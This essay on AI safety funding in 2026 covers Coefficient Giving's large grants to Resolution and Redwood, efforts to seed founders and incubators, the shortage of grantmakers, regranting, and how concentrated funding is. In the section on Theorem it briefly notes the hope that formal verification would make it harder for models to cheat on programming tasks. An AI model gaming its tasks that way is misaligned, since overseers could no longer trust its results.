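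The grant gives Resolution $108 million outright and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. This looks a little like the staged funding that Nelson recommended, but he wanted planners to release more money when early results favoured a design, whereas Resolution's extra money depends on its growth. Resolution could hire well and receive the rest of the money even if one of its agendas failed, so closing weak agendas is a job for Irving and his research directors.

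Irving listed six initial areas in his interview: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (patterns in a model's character), agent foundations and philosophy. If the staff were divided equally, each area would have 7 to 13 people. This whole range is above the lower critical mass that Kenna and Berche estimated for applied mathematics, and its top end reaches their upper critical mass. Agent foundations has been without a large host organization since MIRI stopped supporting it.

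The six areas are not fully independent, though, because they share a leader, a funder and a heavy reliance on AI systems that can do much of the research. Irving thinks theory suits this plan because a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody can fully check a researcher's judgement about which theorem to prove. Resolution admits that automation might not work in time, which would set back all six areas.

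Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research to expand work it was already known for, such as AI control.

### Founders and incubators

Coefficient is also trying to create organisations. Project Tailwind, which it launched on 9 September 2026, is a call for people willing to found ambitious safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes talent as the bottleneck and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Scouts will look for others. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), there are three levels of funding:

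- $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage;
- $2 million to $20 million for a new organisation with a more developed plan;
- $20 million to more than $200 million for expansion.

Even the lowest level is generous beside the $100,000 to $300,000 that Marius Hobbhahn had suggested for a small new group.

Coefficient was headhunting founders before Tailwind began. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of its AI governance team advertised for recruiters to do this full time and offered $5,000 for successful referrals.

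In 2026 Coefficient also approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The decision came 12 days after the first conversation. BetaKit reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* that he is also leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI. It isn't clear how he will divide his time. The institute may bring new kinds of people into alignment, but it has no agenda of its own yet.

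Mendel's example of successful seeding began when Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to pay for computing for one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and, after several conversations with Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, gave them $1 million to start something ambitious in formal verification, which is mathematically proving that software does what it should. They founded the company Theorem, and say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. Mendel hoped such work would make it harder for models to cheat on programming tasks, though its value for alignment is indirect.

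Incubators offer founders advice and contacts as well as money. Kidd listed several in *AI safety undervalues founders*, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Constellation's incubator and Halcyon Futures, and thought the field had needed them sooner. He was most enthusiastic about Halcyon, which had helped launch at least seven organisations. Two of them, Goodfire and Transluce, do interpretability research.

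Oliver Habryka was excited about two of the seven, quite negative about one, and neutral or confused about the rest. He feared that young people who set out to found something in "AI safety" would end up selling training tasks to the big AI companies. Kidd knew of only two start-ups like that, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka answered that such businesses had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear. Neither had evidence on what the founders would have done without an incubator.

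### Why scarce grantmakers favour large grants

Manifund counted about 232 grants worth $409 million from Coefficient in 2025, including grants from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. Manifund runs a website where anyone can propose a project, and it gives budgets to part-time grantmakers called regrantors.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.8M |
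| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M | 88 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $370,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $60,000 |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $42,000 |

Coefficient's average grant was 42 times the size of Manifund's and has probably grown since. The 88 grants for 2026 in its public database at the start of November averaged about $3.3 million, and those didn't include the grants to Resolution, Redwood or Tsimerman. Smaller grants may be added later, which would lower the average.

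Part of the explanation is that Coefficient has more money than people to give it away. When money is the limit, a funder should choose the grants that do the most good per dollar. When staff time is the limit, it should choose those that do the most good per hour:

*good per hour* = *good per dollar* × *size of grant* ÷ *hours spent on it*

Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* in May 2026 that creating new grantees takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing old grants or answering applications. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that renewing a $10 million grant takes 100 hours, while finding a founder for a $1 million project takes 200. The renewal moves $100,000 per hour of work and the new project moves $5,000, so the new project would have to do 20 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of staff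 time.

In late 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three people investigating grants, or about $47 million in grants per person for the year. Its job notice *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025) says the team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. With more staff, the team hoped to reopen its 2025 call for proposals and perhaps keep it open permanently.

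Hiring grantmakers costs very little compared with the money they move. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and the job notice listed only salaries under $300,000. But Mendel explained that the team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and that most of them would rather do research. Coefficient therefore competes for these people with fellowships that need mentors and agendas that need leads. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a partial solution, a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers.

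The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the shortage was as bad as Muehlhauser said. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to make similar grants. He argued that either the job was easy enough for Coefficient to do the same, or that fund was doing harm. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted money from other sources, and that others didn't meet Coefficient's bar for extra funding or were waiting for review. He added that most of his team's new staff time would go into strategy and finding founders, which takes much longer than judging applications.

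Alexander was largely right about scaling established agendas, since funders don't need rare expertise to see that METR could use more money. His argument is much weaker for seeding new ones.

Muehlhauser's team had moved towards seeding despite the extra work, because forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner made some gaps seem urgent. It closed an open request for proposals to free up staff. This gives it more new organisations, but they come from its own staff's ideas, and without an open call the team is less likely to hear about ideas it hadn't considered.

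Regranting gets around the shortage by relying on people who already have other jobs. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $154,000 each. At that rate, Coefficient would need 6,500 regrantors to spend $1 billion, so although regrantors can find new agendas, they can't fund the growth of many of them.

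### Judging seeding and scaling by these grants

Manifund's best example is Timaeus, which received its first $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in 2023. Manifund treats that money like a stake in a start-up and estimates that its value grew 53-fold, to $7.6 million, when Timaeus became part of Resolution. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

The calculation measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, which may have little to do with whether Timaeus has made AI safer. It also relies on a single success. If that stake were the only return on all the regrants, they would have earned about $1.46 per dollar, far short of the 20-fold advantage in the example above. But regrantors don't take up much of Coefficient's time, so their grants shouldn't have to meet that standard.

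Seeding and scaling can also be stages of the same process. Timaeus, for example, grew from that small first grant into part of Resolution. This is close to Nelson's advice, but nobody has published a matching list of the agendas that funders started and then closed, so readers can't tell how many attempts it took to produce the successful ones.

Coefficient's plans give some support to the critic's warning to founders not to "start the 5th evals company". Muehlhauser's list of projects that ought to exist includes more specialised auditors of AI companies, a scorecard comparing the companies, and tools for monitoring how models reason. These may all be useful, and a model's developer shouldn't be the only one to test it, but they would add organisations more than agendas. The two interpretability groups that Halcyon helped to launch are also in a crowded area, although one commenter thought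 Goodfire's approach was unusual.

The objection fits Theorem and Timaeus less well. Gross went to a funder, took advice and came away with a larger plan, and the result wasn't a copy of an existing safety organisation. Murfet's mathematics was outside alignment until people with small budgets paid to bring it in. In both cases a researcher already had the idea and the funder made it bigger. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that funders who want new agendas should shift some of their time from writing lists of gaps to listening to researchers.

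Supporters of scaling can reply to the critic that many neglected agendas already exist and just need more people. Suppose a field has one agenda with 300 people and 30 agendas with ten each, so the effective number of agendas is 3.9 by the formula for unequal sizes, and sixty more people then join the field.

| Where the 60 people go | Effective number of agendas |
|---|---|
| The largest agenda | 3.3 |
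| Six of the small agendas, doubling each | 4.6 |
| Six new agendas with ten people each | 4.7 |

Doubling the size of small agendas adds almost as much variety as starting new ones, and it doesn't require anyone to find six untried ideas. Resolution's grant mostly does this, since far fewer people work on theory than on experiments with language models. Redwood's grant is harder to classify because control was small a few years ago, but it was among Open Philanthropy's favourites by 2025 and many newcomers now choose it.

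Scaling established agendas can still make new ones harder to seed by taking the people they need. Resolution acknowledges that few experienced researchers could help found organisations, and that it may be recruiting some of them. It also worries that its preference for experienced staff will leave fewer openings for young researchers with their own ideas. It intends to use a small part of its grant to fund work elsewhere, but that funding won't replace the potential founders it hires.

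### How much depends on one funder's judgement

Coefficient's staff strongly influence which agendas grow. Open Philanthropy warned applicants in 2025 that its 21 areas reflected what its evaluators knew about and weren't a list of the most important problems. According to the job notice, the team relies heavily on its grantmakers' own opinions, often about entire agendas.

One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for interpretability and theory, because nobody else there knew those subjects as well. The colleague suspected that other areas were going without money for the same reason. If that's right, the number of agendas Coefficient can support depends on how many its grantmakers understand. Three people splitting the 74 agendas in Arb Research's survey would each cover about 25.

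An outside critic who had held three calls with Coefficient reached a similar conclusion. The critic thought Coefficient could fund work on what the critic considered the hard parts of alignment, but mostly didn't because few of its grantmakers understood why those parts were hard. Explaining this to them was difficult because almost everyone who talks to a funder wants money. The critic thought that hiring one grantmaker who understood might double the amount of really well-directed money.

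Faster decisions make each person's judgement matter more. A typical grant now needs approval from just one person besides its investigator. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, which led to a $500,000 grant, was slow and reached an uncertain conclusion. Irving's record, by contrast, was well known in 2026. Still, a grant 320 times as large as MIRI's deserves outside criticism, and Coefficient hasn't published any.

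In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it would normally donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants don't depend on what those companies are worth. This addresses financial bias but not shared opinions about research.

Other funders are growing too. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient provided about 72 per cent of the listed funders' money in 2025 and should provide about 54 per cent in 2026. The effective number of funders, calculated with the same formula as for agendas, would rise from 1.8 to 3.0. These totals count some money twice, and much of the money goes to policy and other work. The 2026 figures are also partly forecasts. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to provide $250 million, but the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November.

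The funders are less independent than they appear, because some share the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn provided the rest. Both men also contribute to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Habryka announced in July.

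Small agendas are the most vulnerable when a funder changes its mind. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth because it objected to his public statements, although he had received a smaller grant earlier. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for Refine and many independent researchers, announced in August that it was closing. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give about $4 million in 2026.

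Manifund (2025) argued that regranting counteracts this concentration by starting independent organisations that don't need an established fundraising operation. Lightcone Commons might do the same with more money. It expected to give about $45 million in its first round, and its 15 evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Richard Ngo, who are likely to favour different work than Coefficient's staff do. The second round was due to close in mid-December 2026, and Lightcone hopes to move to monthly rounds. Researchers whose agendas Coefficient turns down would then have somewhere else to apply, though Lightcone's first round was less than a twentieth of what Coefficient expected to give that year.
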